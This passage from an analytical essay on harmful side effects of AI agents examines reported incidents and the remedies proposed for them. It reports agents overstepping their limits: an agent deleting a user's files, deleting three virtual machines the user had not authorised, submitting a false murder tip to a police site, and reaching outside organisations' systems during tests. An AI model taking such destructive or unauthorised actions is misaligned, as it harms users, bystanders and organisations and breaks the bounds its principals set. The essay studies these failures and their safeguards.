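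According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, Sottiaux said that the deletions were undesirable even when a user had deliberately turned the protections off. OpenAI planned three remedies:

- Updating the developer message, which gives the model its standing instructions
- Guiding more users towards safer permission settings
- Adding further safeguards

New instructions may help, but a rule about personal files gives a model no reason to stop if it predicts that its command will delete only a temporary folder. An impact penalty has the same limitation if the agent calculates it from that prediction. Safer settings are more promising because the sandbox restricts the command whatever the model predicts. But users who turned the protections off to avoid interruptions may do so again.

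The agent could also check the location before deleting anything. Suppose the check takes one second and the user would lose 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, if the home directory were deleted. The check is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is greater than 1 in 360,000. An agent can therefore decide to check with little information about a particular user's tolerance.

If Shumer's agent was running with full access, the fifth assumption, that users will keep giving feedback, failed most clearly. Full access lets the agent act without waiting for the user to respond, so the first feedback it received was Shumer stopping it. The second assumption, that someone can decide in advance how much damage to accept in exchange for task performance, also failed. A single setting applied the same tolerance for damage to temporary files and to everything else Shumer owned. Shumer noticed the damage,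 but only in time to save what was left.

### Three machines the user had not named

In a case from inside OpenAI, the user gave a much narrower permission, authorising Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server elsewhere). OpenAI published a summary of the case by the model that monitors its employees' coding agents, and the three machines are labelled 1, 2 and 3 in that summary.

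Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of project files. It stopped when the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

An agent using the querying methods of Zhang, Durfee and Singh would have handled this better, because it would have treated machines 5, 6 and 7 as locked until the user said otherwise.

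Feedback was available here, since the user was present and objected, but the second assumption failed. The user had decided in advance what the clean-up could destroy, but that decision covered three particular machines, and Sol applied it to three others that were in use. A user's consent to one loss is weak evidence of consent to another that looks similar.

The user also noticed too late to prevent the damage. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone else was using the machines. If a colleague's work was on machine 6, the sixth assumption also failed, because the user couldn't have given permission on the colleague's behalf.

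OpenAI learned of this case through its own monitoring, which most customers don't have. It advises them to supervise coding agents, particularly during long tasks. This advice depends on users noticing damage and continuing to give feedback, but people are most likely to stop watching during long tasks.

### A false tip to the police

Outsiders have even less protection, because they may not know that an agent is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's testing and internal work. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and reached data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

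One of the affected organisations spoke publicly. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performing them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

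Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after it was submitted, when Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They searched the site's records and found the submission marked as spam, so nobody had forwarded it to them. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials then met representatives of Anthropic. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the department's complaint that it had heard nothing for months.

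Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. That seems fair for the Philadelphia tip, which ended up in spam, so no detective spent time on it. But that was luck, and if the tip had reached an investigator, it could have wasted hours of work or given a grieving family false hope.

The sixth assumption, that the user speaks for everyone affected, failed here. Claude was performing a task it had made up during Anthropic's own work, and nobody involved could speak for the police or the victim's family. The fourth assumption failed too, because the people affected didn't notice the side effect until the company responsible told them.

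A penalty for changing the world would probably have been too weak to prevent this. One more entry in a database of tips hardly affects which states the agent can reach or what it can achieve later. The harm comes from what a reader of the tip might believe, which these penalties don't measure. A rule against submitting invented information to real organisations would be a better safeguard, and it wouldn't require the agent to estimate how much each recipient would mind.

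Anthropic told reporters that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting access protects outsiders from those tests even if the model's judgement is poor, but it doesn't protect them from customers' agents, many of which need the web to do their jobs.

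### Who accepted the risk?

One response to the deletions is that users knew what they were agreeing to. One article about the case is titled "The Warning Was in the Manual". Sottiaux's explanation begins with the settings users had chosen, and full access is plainly riskier than a sandbox. OpenAI had also warned in its system card for GPT-5.6, dated the day before Shumer's loss, that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended.

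An adult who turns off a safety feature takes on some responsibility for what follows, and a company can't guarantee that a powerful tool will never make mistakes. But accepting the risk of damage doesn't mean tolerating the damage when it happens.

Suppose approval prompts take ten minutes of a developer's time on each of 250 working days, or about 42 hours a year. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that an agent without prompts will destroy 200 hours of work, an expected loss of 2 hours. Switching the prompts off is then worth the risk, but the developer would still never give up 200 hours of work to have one folder tidied. An agent that treats full access as a sign of high tolerance for damage mistakes acceptance of a small risk for acceptance of the loss itself.

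To judge the bet, the developer also has to know the odds. In this example, the developer should keep the prompts if the chance of losing the work is above about 21%. Someone using a model released the day before can't know the odds from experience, and few people are likely to look for them in a long technical report.

Many of the victims in the public reports may not have chosen automatic approval. Users who had chosen it account for 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, though the true share could be higher because some of the others may not have mentioned their settings. The reports cover many products and aren't a random sample, so the similarity between this share and the quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions that start without approval prompts isn't evidence that prompts make no difference.

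A permission that a user grants for one task can also apply to everything the agent does afterward. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

#### Letting users decide after the fact

Users wouldn't have to accept so much risk if they could undo an agent's work. The researchers who collected the 290 reports built YoloFS, a file system that keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also records what each command changed, so the agent can find and undo its own mistakes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system can ask the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

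This gives the user something close to an inaction baseline. The original files stay unchanged, so the user can compare them with the agent's version or discard the changes. The user judges actual damage, which is easier than guessing what a command will do.

In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the harmful changes seemed to the agent to serve its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users.

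A system like this could have saved Shumer's files if Shumer had looked at the changes before accepting them. A tired user might approve the final list as carelessly as any other prompt, although thousands of deleted personal files should be hard to miss. The system wouldn't have helped the Philadelphia police, because a local file system can't recall a form the agent has already sent.

#### Are these cases rare?

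The total number of harmful incidents depends on how many victims wrote public reports that the researchers found. It would be about 1,600 if one victim in ten did, and 158,000 if only one in a thousand did. Defenders of current agents can also point out that the study found only 158 incidents with confirmed harm in about two years, although coding agents have millions of users. The AI Incident Database doesn't give the total either, because it groups cases with the same system, causes and harms under the first one reported.

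OpenAI also describes the rates of serious misbehaviour among agents used by its own staff as low. But at the rate it later estimated for Sol, a heavy user would still see several such actions a year.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a more systematic count. The company searched about 481 million internal transcripts, including those from evaluations and training runs. It found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others as severe. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access but did.

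That is one incident in about 120 million transcripts. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, without which an agent can hardly harm strangers online. Among the roughly 9.2 million that did show signs of it, the rate was one in 2.3 million. Three of the incidents came from a group of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The rate in that group was one in 47,000, more than 2,500 times the rate for all the transcripts.

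None of these rates applies directly to customers, who give their agents different tasks and use models with more safeguards. The rates also depend on how well Anthropic searched. Its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. The count also leaves out milder harm, such as a false tip to the police.
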